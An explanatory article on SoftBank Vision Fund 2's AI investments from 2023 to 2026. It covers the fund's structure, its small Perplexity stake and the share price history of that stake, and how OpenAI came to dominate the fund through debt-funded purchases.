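# SoftBank Vision Fund 2's generative AI investments, 2023 to 2025: Perplexity, OpenAI and others

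## What Vision Fund 2 is and how it returned to investing

SoftBank Vision Fund 2 is a technology investment fund launched in 2019 by SoftBank Group, a Japanese company whose founder, Masayoshi Son, is its chairman and chief executive. A SoftBank subsidiary runs the fund alongside Vision Fund 1, which dates from 2017, and two smaller funds for Latin America. According to SoftBank Group's *SoftBank Vision Funds* (2025), the funds invest for the medium to long term in fast-growing companies that use AI. SoftBank cut back its investing in 2022 after heavy losses. When it returned, it focused mainly on AI. In 2024 and 2025, Vision Fund 2 bought into several companies that work with generative AI, software that produces text, pictures or code on request. These included the search company Perplexity and, on a far larger scale, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

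### How a late-stage venture fund works

A venture fund buys minority stakes in private companies, which raise money in rounds, usually lettered (Series A, Series B and so on). A late-stage fund tends to invest once a company has customers and revenue. In each round, the company issues new shares and agrees with investors on a pre-money valuation, which is what the company is worth before their money arrives. The post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money, and a new investor's stake is its investment divided by the post-money valuation. One investor, the lead, normally negotiates the price, and the others accept it.

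Private shares have no daily market price, so every quarter the fund has to estimate what each holding is worth, known as its fair value. The estimate often starts from the price in the latest funding round, but the fund's managers also consider how the business is doing and the share prices of similar listed companies.

Suppose the fund invests $100 million in a company at a pre-money valuation of $900 million. The post-money valuation is $1 billion, and the fund owns 10%. A year later, other investors put in $500 million at a pre-money valuation of $2 billion, which brings the post-money valuation to $2.5 billion. The fund buys none of the new shares, so its stake is diluted to 8%. That stake is now worth $200 million, and the fund reports a gain of $100 million. It has received no cash, because the $500 million went to the company. If the fund still holds all its shares when a third round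 takes place at a pre-money valuation of $1 billion, they are worth $80 million, and the gain has become a loss of $20 million.

The fund normally gets cash when it exits an investment by selling its shares to an acquirer or on the stock market. In the *Investor Briefing* for the last quarter of 2024, Navneet Govil, chief financial officer of the companies that manage the funds, gives examples of a sale and a listing. Vision Fund 1 put $680 million into the American food delivery company DoorDash between 2018 and 2020, then sold its shares over four years at a gain of $7.3 billion. Vision Fund 2 bought shares in Swiggy, an Indian delivery company, at 194 rupees each in July 2021. Swiggy listed at 390 rupees in November 2024 and stood at 541 by the end of the year. A listing replaces the fund's estimate of its shares' value with a market price, but the fund still has to sell the shares to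 get the cash.

"Total fair value" in SoftBank's briefings is acquisition cost plus all gains and losses to date, so it includes holdings that the fund has already sold. Govil, in the *Investor Briefing* for September 2023, put it at $30.5 billion for Vision Fund 2. Of this, $3.2 billion was in exited holdings, $3.6 billion in listed companies and $23.7 billion in private ones, whose values are estimates. The fund had by then distributed $9.1 billion to its investors, more than its sales had brought in. Distributions can exceed sales because SoftBank also counts the proceeds of financing as distributions.

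### Whose money is at risk

Vision Fund 1 had commitments of $98.6 billion. SoftBank had paid in $27.7 billion of its own, and state investors from Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi supplied much of the rest. About $40 billion of the commitments was preferred equity. According to SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026), holders of preferred equity receive a fixed 7% a year on their contributions and come before holders of ordinary equity when the fund pays out or returns capital. Investment losses therefore fall first on the ordinary equity, including SoftBank's. Outside investors who hold ordinary equity also share in the gains when the fund does well.

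Vision Fund 2 has no outside holders of preferred equity, and nearly all of its capital is SoftBank's. By the end of 2024, SoftBank had paid in $58.2 billion and received $9.0 billion in distributions. Its remaining interest was worth $25.6 billion, which left it $23.6 billion short of what it had paid in.

Son is the fund's only investor besides SoftBank, which was the sole source of capital until August 2021. That month he announced that he would invest up to $2.6 billion alongside SoftBank in return for 17.25% of the fund's equity, according to The Star's *Son to make personal investments with SoftBank's Vision Fund* (2021). The Star called this controversial because Son would hold a personal interest in deals that his company was making. Technology valuations fell soon afterwards, and Lee and Mak, in *Masayoshi Son now down $4 bn on SoftBank side deals*, calculated that he had lost more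 than $4 billion on this and similar arrangements. They describe the stake as 17.25% of a vehicle for the fund's unlisted holdings, which is narrower than a share of the whole fund.

It is also unclear how much cash Son has put in, because SoftBank's accounts treat his co-investment vehicle's contributions as money still owed. In March 2026 SoftBank Group recorded a claim of ¥500.4 billion (about $3.1 billion) on the vehicle, the fund's only outside investor. The claim grows as SoftBank charges premiums on it. SoftBank valued the vehicle's interest in the fund at the same ¥500.4 billion. A year earlier, the interest was worth nothing and the vehicle owed ¥455.7 billion. The vehicle owes the money, so its risk is real, but SoftBank has been covering the cost in the meantime.

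This structure gives SoftBank unusual freedom to enlarge the fund, because it does not have to persuade a pension fund or a foreign government first. It raised the fund's commitments by $6.0 billion in 2024 alone. The management fee also stays within the group. A SoftBank subsidiary charges the fund 0.7% a year of the acquisition cost of its holdings, regardless of their current value, which comes to about $390 million a year based on the cost at the end of 2024. The subsidiary can also earn a performance fee, but it had received none by March 2026.

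### What SoftBank Group owns outside the fund

News reports often say that "SoftBank" bought a company without saying which part of SoftBank. The group also invests directly, and several of its best-known AI assets were not bought by Vision Fund 2. The largest is Arm, the British company whose chip designs run most of the world's smartphones. Vision Fund 1 used to own about a quarter of Arm. In August 2023, shortly before Arm went public, a SoftBank subsidiary bought that stake for $16.1 billion, according to SoftBank Group's *Consolidated Financial Report* (2025). In November 2025, SoftBank also completed its purchase of Ampere, an American designer of data-centre processors, which became a wholly owned subsidiary. Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026) notes that SoftBank has since put Arm, Ampere and the British AI chip company Graphcore into a new AI Computing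 segment. The Vision Funds remain a separate segment.

Some holdings, however, move between SoftBank Group and the fund. In early 2025 SoftBank Group moved its stake in Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, into Vision Fund 2. In the same quarter six of the fund's holdings, including the robotics companies 1X, Agile Robots and Skild AI, went into a new robotics holding company. SoftBank Group expected to own the majority of that company and the fund the rest. These transfers within the group brought the companies no new money, but they changed the fund's list of investments, so any count of its AI deals has to allow for them.

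### The cutback of 2022 and the return of 2023

SoftBank Group lost ¥3.4 trillion across all its investments in fiscal 2021, the year to March 2022, according to its annual report, *ソフトバンクグループレポート 2026* (2026). It lost another ¥835 billion and ¥559 billion in the next two years. Investments were also hard to sell because the market for public listings had shrunk. The value of American venture-backed companies going public fell from $589 billion in 2021 to $41 billion in 2022 and $29 billion in 2023, according to data from the research firm PitchBook in *SoftBank Vision & LatAm Funds*, SoftBank Group's briefing for June 2024. In May 2022 Son announced that SoftBank would go on the defensive and make far fewer new investments.

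In June 2023 he told shareholders that it was time to go back on the offensive, and gave AI as the reason. The buying that followed was modest. In the September 2023 briefing, Govil listed "AI leadership" first among four investment themes but gave no sum for AI investment. The briefing presented generative AI as something that existing holdings were using. Its example was Swiggy, which had been in the portfolio for two years and was using the technology to recommend restaurants and groceries.

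The June 2024 briefing, which also covers the second half of 2023, describes seven new investments by the fund over twelve months. They include a cloud security company, a developer of obesity drugs, a business travel service and a company that assesses insurance claims with computer vision. The briefing describes only one, Perplexity, as generative AI, and the fund bought into it in 2024. These briefings therefore show no new generative AI investment in 2023, and the amount the fund put into AI of any kind that year is unknown. The fund's acquisition cost for investments of every type rose by $2.4 billion between September 2023 and June 2024, which gives a rough ceiling on its AI investment in the period just after Son's announcement.

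According to the same briefing, late-stage valuations in financial technology, e-commerce and business software were still below their 2021 levels in early 2024. SoftBank was returning to AI, the one major part of the market that had not become cheaper.

### The position at the end of 2024

By December 2024, Vision Fund 2 had spent $56.3 billion on investments since its launch and had a cumulative loss of $23.1 billion, or 41% of cost. Vision Fund 1, which had spent $87.8 billion, had a cumulative gain of $23.8 billion. Vision Fund 2's figures at four dates show little change in the first year and a half of renewed investing and a large change in the next year and a half.

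| Vision Fund 2, billions of dollars | Acquisition cost | Cumulative gain or loss | Total fair value | Distributions to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 51.8 | −21.4 | 30.5 | 9.1 |
| June 2024 | 54.2 | −22.9 | 31.3 | 9.2 |
| December 2024 | 56.3 | −23.1 | 33.2 | 9.2 |
| June 2026 | 110.7 | +20.5 | 131.3 | 9.9 |

The last row shows the same pattern as the earlier numerical example, on a much larger scale. Alex Clavel (2026), in *Message from SoftBank Vision Funds CEO*, reports that the fund made $44.7 billion in investment gains in the year to March 2026, which turned its cumulative result positive. Most of the gains came from OpenAI. Yet SoftBank Group's briefing for June 2026 shows that total fair value had grown by $98 billion since the end of 2024, partly through new spending, while distributions had grown by $0.7 billion.

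In calendar 2024, Vision Fund 2 and the Latin America funds made 22 new investments for $3.9 billion. Govil presented them as a stack of three layers: applications, infrastructure and hardware. Only the combined total is public, not the split between layers. That total includes up to $2 billion for OpenAI, of which $1.5 billion was approved in 2024 but closed only in January 2025. It also includes Wayve, although the fund had not yet paid for that stake, and holdings that SoftBank Group transferred to the fund. Without OpenAI, about $1.9 billion remains for 21 companies, an average of about $90 million each.

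The figure of 22 covers every new investment that year, and not all of them were in AI companies in the ordinary sense. One was Metsera, which develops weight-loss drugs.

SoftBank's annual report for 2025 gives a different number. In *Message from SoftBank Vision Funds CEO*, Clavel (2025) counts 27 new investments in AI companies, including OpenAI, Perplexity, the data company Databricks and the workplace search company Glean. The two counts do not contradict each other, because they cover different periods and different sets of investments. Clavel's covers fiscal 2024, which ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and overlaps with Govil's calendar 2024 by only nine months. Clavel also counts only investments in AI companies, while Govil counted all new investments. Subtracting one number from the other therefore does not give the number of deals in early 2025.

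SoftBank has since replaced the three layers with categories tied to artificial super intelligence (ASI), Son's term for AI far more capable than humans. The June 2026 briefing lists four: AI Platforms, AI Compute, AI Infrastructure and Physical AI (robots and self-driving systems). SoftBank calls the holdings that fit these categories "ASI-ready" and values them at $123 billion across all its funds, roughly 72% of the funds' remaining holdings. It calls the other holdings "AI-enabled".

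SoftBank's own managers decide which category each company belongs to, and many of the companies were in the portfolio long before the categories existed. The AI Platforms category includes ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and a Vision Fund 1 investment. The Physical AI category includes AutoStore, a Norwegian maker of warehouse robots whose falling share price was a main cause of Vision Fund 2's losses between July and September 2023.

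## Perplexity: a small stake in an AI search company

Aravind Srinivas, a former OpenAI researcher, founded Perplexity in San Francisco in 2022 with Denis Yarats, Johnny Ho and Andy Konwinski. The company calls its product an "answer engine". It returns a written answer with links to its sources, rather than the list of links a conventional search engine gives. In a January 2024 blog post that Contrary Research quotes, Srinivas promised that users would no longer have to click through links and compare what they found.

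### How the product works

When someone asks Perplexity a question, such as when the Bank of Japan last raised interest rates, its software searches the web and passes text from pages that look relevant to a large language model along with the question. The model writes an answer from that text, and Perplexity displays it with links to the pages. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. A language model working alone has only its training data, so its answers can be months out of date, and it sometimes makes things up. The search supplies current text, and the links let the reader check the answer. The answer can still be wrong if a page contains errors or the model misreads it.

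Perplexity offered a free version and a paid one, Perplexity Pro. In June 2024, Pro cost $20 a month or $200 a year on the web, according to SoftBank Corp. (2024), the SoftBank telecom company that distributes the product in Japan. Subscribers could choose which language model answered their questions, upload unlimited files and generate images.

Most of the models Perplexity used belonged to other companies. In June 2024 its product ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Llama, a model that Meta lets others download and adapt (Robson, 2024, *SoftBank to invest in US search startup Perplexity AI at $3bn valuation*). Perplexity made its own models, called Sonar, by training Llama further. According to Huxiu's *3个90后创业4年，公司估值2000亿* (2026), its best answers depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which all compete with it. Perplexity is therefore mainly an application company, which builds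 products on models, rather than a model company like OpenAI. This saves it the cost of training large models from scratch, but its suppliers can raise their prices or restrict its access.

### The June 2024 deal

On 27 June 2024, Bloomberg's *SoftBank to Back AI Startup Perplexity at $3 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported that Vision Fund 2 would invest between $10 million and $20 million in Perplexity as part of a $250 million round. The figures came from unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the terms could still change. Both companies declined to comment. Clavel later listed Perplexity among the funds' new investments, which confirms the investment but not the amount.

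If the report was right, the fund supplied 4% to 8% of the round. It probably did not set the price, because Clark and Mascarenhas reported in *AI Startup Perplexity in Talks to Raise Money at $3 Billion Valuation* that Bessemer Venture Partners was in talks to lead the round. Perplexity was valued at $520 million in January 2024 and $1 billion in April, according to Contrary Research's *Perplexity's 15x Year* (2024), so the fund invested at about three times the April valuation.

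Bloomberg presented the deal as a sign that SoftBank was about to speed up its AI investing. The investment was small compared with the 2024 average of about $90 million for new companies other than OpenAI. SoftBank Group also invested $200 million directly in the medical data company Tempus AI that year.

### The partnership in Japan

SoftBank already had a commercial reason to be interested in Perplexity. On 17 June, ten days before the Bloomberg report, SoftBank Corp. announced that customers of its three mobile brands could get Perplexity Pro free for a year. No other Japanese mobile operator could make the offer. SoftBank Corp. handled the applications, and Perplexity provided the service. The announcement did not mention an investment or any payment by SoftBank Corp. to Perplexity.

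Each free subscription had a list price of ¥29,500 a year on Android phones. At the exchange rate of the time, 100,000 of them would have been worth about $18 million, roughly the top of the range for the fund's investment. Perplexity would have given up less revenue than that, since most of those customers would never have paid for Pro. In return, it reached many potential subscribers in Japan. *Perplexity AI Expands in Japan with SoftBank Partnership* points out that the operator could attract customers interested in AI without building its own service.

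According to the same article, the partnership was first announced in April 2024, before the reported investment. Bloomberg wrote that the investment "shores up an existing business tie-up". The order of events suggests that the partnership helped bring Perplexity to the fund's attention, but there is no public evidence that either deal was a condition of the other.

In March 2025, SoftBank Corp. expanded its commercial relationship with Perplexity by agreeing to resell Enterprise Pro, Perplexity's version for companies, after a six-month internal trial, according to Benzinga's *SoftBank Signs Agreement To Resell Perplexity Enterprise Pro*. It planned to have 7,000 salespeople promote the product. In July 2026, SoftBank Corp. announced that it had also become the exclusive Japanese partner of Sierra, another American AI company, which makes customer-service agents (SoftBank Corp., 2026).

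### Later rounds and the value of the stake

Perplexity's valuation tripled again within months, to $9 billion. Entrepreneur India's *IVP-Led USD 500 Mn Round Propels Perplexity to USD 9 Bn Valuation* reported the $500 million round in December 2024. The valuation reached $20 billion in September 2025. Forge, a marketplace for private shares, gives a price per share for each round on its page *Perplexity IPO*. The last column of the table uses those prices to value an investment of $10 million to $20 million made at $11.92 a share, the main price in the fund's round.

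| Date in Forge's records | Post-money valuation | Price per share | Value of the fund's reported investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $3 billion | $11.92 | $10–20 million |
| December 2024 | $9 billion | $32.89 | $28–55 million |
| June 2025 | $14 billion | $49.23 | $41–83 million |
| July 2025 | $18 billion | $62.95 | $53–106 million |
| September 2025 | $20 billion | $69.54 | $58–117 million |
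| November 2026 | $30 billion | $106.90 | $90–179 million |

If $3 billion was the post-money valuation, as Forge reports, the fund bought between 0.33% and 0.67% of Perplexity. Without dilution, that stake would be worth $67 million to $133 million at a $20 billion valuation. But each later round diluted the fund. Assuming total dilution of 20%, the stake would fall to between 0.27% and 0.53%, worth $53 million to $107 million.

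This assumption is unnecessary because the share prices already reflect dilution. Between August 2024 and September 2025, the valuation rose 6.7-fold and the share price 5.8-fold, which implies dilution of about 12.5%. New shares sold to investors explain most of that, and shares for employees may explain the rest. Sacra's *Valuation & Funding History* gives the same $69.54 for September 2025. Access IPOs' *Perplexity Stock* gives $119.23 for the fund's round, ten times Forge's figure, which suggests that Perplexity later split each share into ten. *Perplexity Stock* also gives a slightly lower valuation for that round, $2.87 billion.

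The November 2026 row is less reliable. Dividing the valuation by the share price gives about 288 million shares in September 2025 but only 281 million in November 2026, although Perplexity had just issued at least 28 million new shares. The numbers would fit better if $30 billion were the pre-money valuation. Forge also lists two identical blocks of $3 billion and counts both in Perplexity's total funding, so the round may have raised $6 billion, or Forge may have entered one block twice.

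Even a correct share price can overstate the value of an older holding. According to Forge, investors in each round have a liquidation preference, which means that if the company is sold, they are entitled to their purchase price back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If a buyer paid $15 billion for Perplexity, the November 2026 investors could reclaim all their money instead of taking half of what their shares had cost. That would leave the fund with less than its percentage stake suggests. The fund's shares carry the same right, but it covers only $11.92 a share, a much smaller part of their current value.

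### Whether the fund bought more

Forge lists "SoftBank" as an investor in August and December 2024, but not in any later round. It gives no amount for December and does not identify which part of SoftBank it means. Investors often buy just enough new shares to keep their percentage, which in December would have cost the fund $1.7 million to $3.3 million. A purchase of that size would hardly change the sums above. A much larger purchase is possible, but Forge's list is weak evidence for it.

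SoftBank Group's briefing for June 2026 lists Perplexity among the five largest investments by all the Vision Funds in the AI Platforms category, with ByteDance, Databricks, Glean and OpenAI. SoftBank did not specify whether it ranked them by cost or by current value. A $20 million investment would be surprising in the top five by cost, given how much the funds usually spend on a company. A ranking by value is easier to explain, because the stake was worth almost six times as much at the September 2025 price. The category may also contain few companies. The ranking therefore does not prove that the fund bought more, and it is weak evidence of the stake's size.

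At the September 2025 price, the reported investment would have been worth less than 0.1% of the $123 billion that SoftBank assigns to its "ASI-ready" holdings. The fund's unrealized gain would have been $48 million to $97 million. The fund had put $9.7 billion into OpenAI by May 2025, at least 485 times the reported Perplexity investment.

### Publishers, suppliers and competitors

Perplexity was already in a dispute with publishers when the fund invested. One of its products summarized news stories, and critics argued that it gave news outlets too little credit. Readers who get a full answer have less reason to visit the page it came from, so publishers lose visits even when Perplexity cites them.

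By 2026, CNN had sued Perplexity for using its stories, videos and images without permission. According to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*, Perplexity asked the judge to cut much of the case, arguing that it is not liable for automated responses to its users' prompts. The argument matters beyond this case because Perplexity's product is automated responses.

Reddit is suing Perplexity and SerpApi, a company that collects search data, alleging that they wrongly took its users' posts from Google's search results. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reported in August that the case could go ahead, and Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* adds that the judge rejected most of the request to dismiss it. Reddit still has to prove its claims.

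Perplexity has had one procedural success. A judge ruled that a group of authors who had sued Perplexity, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Nvidia and xAI together must bring separate cases, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*. The ruling makes the litigation more expensive for the authors but does not decide whether Perplexity infringed their copyright. Separately, two subscribers allege that the company sold fixed-term plans and then sharply cut the service partway through, according to Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*.

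Perplexity's dependence on suppliers is harder to resolve. The company sends each task to whichever model suits it, so it can switch if one supplier becomes too expensive. Its Sonar models provide a partial fallback. In March 2026 it also joined a group organized by the chipmaker Nvidia to develop open models, which could eventually reduce its reliance on competitors. Switching works less well if all the leading suppliers raise their prices together or keep their best models for their own products.

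Google can add AI answers to its existing search business. A judge dismissed antitrust suits over its AI search by the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media, as PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026) reported in October. The ruling removed one possible limit on Google, but it gives Perplexity no defence against copyright claims because it concerned competition law. OpenAI is Perplexity's supplier and competitor, as well as the fund's largest AI holding. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

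### Agents and the $30 billion round

Perplexity's growth in 2026 is the strongest evidence against doubts about its business, and much of that growth came from outside search. In February it launched Perplexity Computer, an AI agent that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer for professional users. Annualized revenue was below $250 million at the start of the year. It passed $450 million in March and $750 million by August, according to Huxiu. In mid-November Srinivas said it had just passed $1 billion, according to Eastmoney's *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026). OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue was about forty times as large.

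Perplexity's executives claim more than 100 million monthly users across its search and agent products, but other data that Huxiu cites suggest 30 million to 45 million.

The agent has also led Perplexity to buy more computing power. Ehsan (2026), in *Perplexity Wants a $30 Billion Valuation Before Its 2028 IPO*, cites a $750 million agreement with Microsoft's cloud service, equal to a year of revenue at the August rate. Revenue growth alone therefore does not show that the business is becoming profitable.

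In August, The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Perplexity Investment at $30 Billion-Plus Valuation* reported that Nvidia might join a multibillion-dollar funding round. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia In Talks To Invest In Perplexity At $30 Billion+ Valuation* (2026) reported that Nvidia had first considered licensing Perplexity's technology or hiring its staff. Forge dates the resulting round to 2 November, at a $30 billion valuation, but does not name the investors, so it is unclear whether Nvidia took part.

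At that valuation, investors paid about 40 times Perplexity's annualized revenue in August, or 30 times its annualized revenue in November. Ehsan argues that an investment by Nvidia would be partly circular, because Perplexity would spend some of the money on computing that runs on Nvidia chips. An investor that also sells chips may accept a higher price than one that can profit only from the shares, and this could affect the fair value that Vision Fund 2 reports.

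A stock market listing would give a more independent price and make it easier for the fund to sell its stake. In June 2026 Srinivas was planning one for 2028, whatever happened to the listings of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Perplexity plans 2028 IPO regardless of Anthropic or OpenAI listings, CNBC reports* (2026). By November he thought 2027 was possible, according to Dobler's *Srinivas* (2026).

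## OpenAI: how one holding came to dominate the fund

In September 2024, Vision Fund 2 paid $500 million for 0.3% of OpenAI. This was less than 1% of what the fund had spent since its launch. By October 2026 it had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI, about half of all its spending, and owned about 13% of the company.

### The purchases

Govil lists the purchases in his briefing for March 2026. The payment dates for the last one come from 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026).

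| Date | Amount | Type | Pre-money valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $0.5 billion | New shares | $150 billion |
| Several dates up to December 2025 | $4.2 billion | Secondary purchases | Varied |
| March 2025 (agreement) to December 2025 (completion) | $30 billion | New shares | $260 billion |
| February 2026 (agreement); $10 billion each in April, July and October | $30 billion | New shares | $730 billion |

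The amounts add up to slightly more than $64.6 billion because of rounding. The fund made the secondary purchases from existing shareholders, so OpenAI received none of that money. These purchases include a tender offer (an open offer to buy holders' shares at a set price) that closed in January 2025.

The fund had paid only $9.7 billion by May 2025, so it paid about $25 billion more between then and December. Most of that money bought shares at the price agreed in March, although OpenAI's valuation had by then reached $500 billion. A forward contract is a binding agreement to buy later at a fixed price, and it gains value when the shares rise above that price. SoftBank Group values its OpenAI forward contract every quarter and records any change as an investment gain or loss, according to the company-data site Envalith. It could therefore report profits on shares it had not yet paid for.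 Its gain on OpenAI from April to September 2025 was ¥2,156.7 billion, or roughly $15 billion, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025).

According to Quartr, the fund owned 11% of OpenAI after the December payment. The 2026 round raised $122 billion from all investors at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, diluting the fund's 11% to about 9.4%. The fund's own $30 billion bought another 3.5%, bringing its stake to the 13% SoftBank reports. For that stake, the fund paid an average price that values OpenAI at about $500 billion, so it would lose money only if the valuation fell below that level or new shares diluted its stake much further.

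### Govil's case in November 2024

On a call in November 2024, an analyst asked Govil when the first OpenAI investment would pay off, given its high price. Govil answered that OpenAI had "a clear roadmap for growth and an eventual IPO" (SoftBank Group, *FY24Q2 Global Conference Call Q&A*, 2024).

Govil's argument was mostly about growth. OpenAI's revenue had risen from $28 million to $3.7 billion in less than two years, and he expected about $4 billion for 2024, more than 70% of it recurring. The next largest competitor, Anthropic, had about $1 billion in revenue. ChatGPT had 350 million monthly users, compared with 70 million for Anthropic and 300 million for Google's Gemini. The price was about 12.5 times OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue, which he said was in line with fast-growing subscription software companies.

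He also said the investment belonged in Vision Fund 2 rather than with the parent company because the fund takes minority stakes that are "more financial returns driven rather than a platform strategy driven". When the analyst asked whether SoftBank had got anything else, such as a distribution deal in Japan, Govil declined to discuss specifics but said the fund had the same rights as Thrive Capital, the lead investor, which had put in about $750 million. Those rights included access to company information, a right of first refusal when other holders sell, and a right to join in their sales.

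### How the case held up

Govil was right about OpenAI's growth. A price of $150 billion at 12.5 times revenue implies a forecast of about $12 billion in revenue for 2025, three times the 2024 figure. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT every week by March 2026.

His argument about price applies less well to the later purchases, which account for nearly all the money. The $260 billion valuation of March 2025 was almost 22 times the same $12 billion forecast. If OpenAI earned $10 billion in every quarter of 2026, the $730 billion valuation for that year's purchase would still be about 18 times annual revenue. Investors may reasonably pay more for a company that has shown it can grow, but the comparison with ordinary software companies no longer supports the price.

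OpenAI's lead over Anthropic also shrank. In Govil's comparison, OpenAI had been four times as large. SoftBank Group's briefing for June 2026, citing The Information, puts the annualized revenue of all AI start-ups at more than $80 billion, with 89% of it from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies therefore had at least $71 billion by May. OpenAI's share of that was no more than about $40 billion, the level it reached in the third quarter after further growth, so Anthropic's must have been at least $31 billion.

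The description of OpenAI as a purely financial investment is the hardest part to defend, because SoftBank also has business ties to the company. In February 2026, SoftBank was about to start a service with OpenAI to help Japanese companies adopt AI, according to Adnkronos (2026). In April it brought more than 100 founders and chief executives from the funds' portfolio to San Francisco, partly to make use of OpenAI's position in the market. OpenAI's place in SoftBank's "AI Platforms" category proves little, because that label does not mean the same thing as the "platform strategy" Govil had ruled out.

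The data centre contracts are larger. In *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*, Singh describes long-term leases for OpenAI to use SoftBank-backed sites in Texas and Ohio. In Ohio, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy expects to build and own an eight-gigawatt complex and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The fund still holds a minority stake, but SoftBank as a whole now depends on OpenAI as a customer as well as an investment.

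### The fund with and without OpenAI

By the end of March 2026, the fund had spent $34.6 billion on OpenAI and had not yet paid any of that year's $30 billion investment. SoftBank valued the holding at $79.6 billion, close to 11% of OpenAI's $730 billion valuation.

| Vision Fund 2 at March 2026, billions of dollars | Acquisition cost | Total fair value | Cumulative gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
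| Whole fund | 97.7 | 118.7 | +21.0 |
| OpenAI | 34.6 | 79.6 | +45.0 |
| Everything else | 63.1 | 39.1 | −24.0 |

In March 2026, the fund's investments other than OpenAI, including those it had already sold, stood 38% below cost. At the end of 2024, when OpenAI was still a small holding, the whole fund had been $23.1 billion below cost. The other investments therefore did not recover overall in the next 15 months, even though the fund had added AI companies and its payments company PayPay had listed at a profit. PayPay was worth $4.5 billion in March 2026, against a cost of $2.1 billion, so without it the other investments were more than 38% below cost.

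The fund still depended on OpenAI in the quarter to March 2026. OpenAI's new funding round added about $25 billion to the value of the fund's holding, while the fund as a whole gained $24.4 billion. OpenAI also made up half of the $159 billion value of all the Vision Funds' remaining holdings, and 87% of the $91 billion in holdings that SoftBank then classed as "ASI-ready".

The other holdings did somewhat better over the next six months. SoftBank left OpenAI's share value unchanged, so Vision Fund 2's reported investment gains of ¥372.9 billion, about $2.3 billion, came from the rest of the portfolio. That reduces the shortfall on everything else to roughly $22 billion. By the end of September, SoftBank had invested $54.6 billion in OpenAI and valued its stake at $99.6 billion. The two new payments raised both figures equally, so the paper gain was still $45 billion.

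### How SoftBank paid

SoftBank Group had to find most of the money, which it raised by selling assets and borrowing. In October 2025 it sold its entire stake in the chipmaker Nvidia for $5.83 billion and planned to put part of the proceeds into OpenAI.

For the 2026 purchase, SoftBank first arranged a bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term financing. The agreement, signed in March, let it borrow up to $40 billion, mainly for OpenAI. It drew a total of $30 billion in April and July, when two $10 billion payments to OpenAI were due. By 15 September it had repaid the loan early, and it then cancelled the unused $10 billion.

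日本時事新聞 lists the main sources of the repayment:

- SoftBank took out a term loan, which has a fixed repayment date, for $11.87 billion.
- It raised $7.35 billion through a forward sale of all its shares in the chipmaker Intel. The buyer pays in advance, and SoftBank settles later. Intel's share price then rose, which caused SoftBank a loss of ¥321.9 billion on the contract, although its Intel shares gained more than ¥1 trillion over the same six months.
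- It borrowed another $5 billion against its shares in Arm. That brought the loan to about $25 billion, according to 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026).

SoftBank funded the October payment with foreign-currency bonds it had issued in September. In August, Vision Fund 2 itself had borrowed $10 billion in what SoftBank calls a loan using OpenAI shares. Singh explains that the collateral is the borrower's cash account and that the shares are not formally pledged. But if the shares lose enough value, the borrower may have to add cash or repay the loan.

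Much of this borrowing replaced other borrowing, so adding up the sums overstates SoftBank's new debt. From April to September the group raised ¥17.2 trillion and repaid ¥9.7 trillion. Its finance costs more than doubled to ¥790.7 billion, about $5 billion. For comparison, the Vision Funds together sold holdings for $7.3 billion in the whole year to March 2026.

### Concentration and debt

By August 2026, funding had become the main question about SoftBank's accounts. Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank’s debt-fuelled AI bet faces its reckoning at earnings*, expected OpenAI to make the results look better but asked how Son would meet tens of billions of dollars in AI commitments as existing debt came due. Analysts were focused on the same problem, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings* (2026).

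Singh objects that several risks now depend on one private company. If OpenAI ran into trouble, SoftBank's reported profits would fall, the lenders behind the $10 billion loan could demand cash, and the data centres could lose their main tenant. SoftBank could sell other assets to cover a loss, as a fund with many unrelated holdings could, but its other large assets include Arm, whose shares would probably fall in any general loss of confidence in AI.

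In response, SoftBank points to its borrowing policy, under which it aims to keep net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings in normal times and below 35% in an emergency, and to hold enough cash to cover two years of bond repayments. At the end of September the ratio was 15.9%, and cash and similar resources had risen to ¥5.0 trillion from ¥2.3 trillion in June.

The September ratio slightly understates SoftBank's leverage, because SoftBank still held the money it would pay OpenAI on 1 October. SoftBank's published figures imply holdings of about ¥71 trillion and net debt of about ¥11 trillion. After the October payment, the ratio would be close to 18%. Halving the value of OpenAI would then raise it to about 20%, still below the limit. SoftBank's total holdings would have to lose about 29% of their value for the ratio to reach 25%.

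A fall in OpenAI alone would probably not break SoftBank's limits, but a long decline across AI companies could. The same figures imply that SoftBank's holdings lost about 14% of their value between June and September, even though it added another $10 billion of OpenAI shares in July. Two more quarters like that would bring the ratio close to 25%.

### The November 2026 results

On 10 November SoftBank Group reported a net loss of ¥1.115 trillion, about $7.0 billion, for July to September. Analysts had expected a small profit, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). The group had made ¥2.5 trillion in the same quarter a year earlier (Kageyama, *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, 2026).

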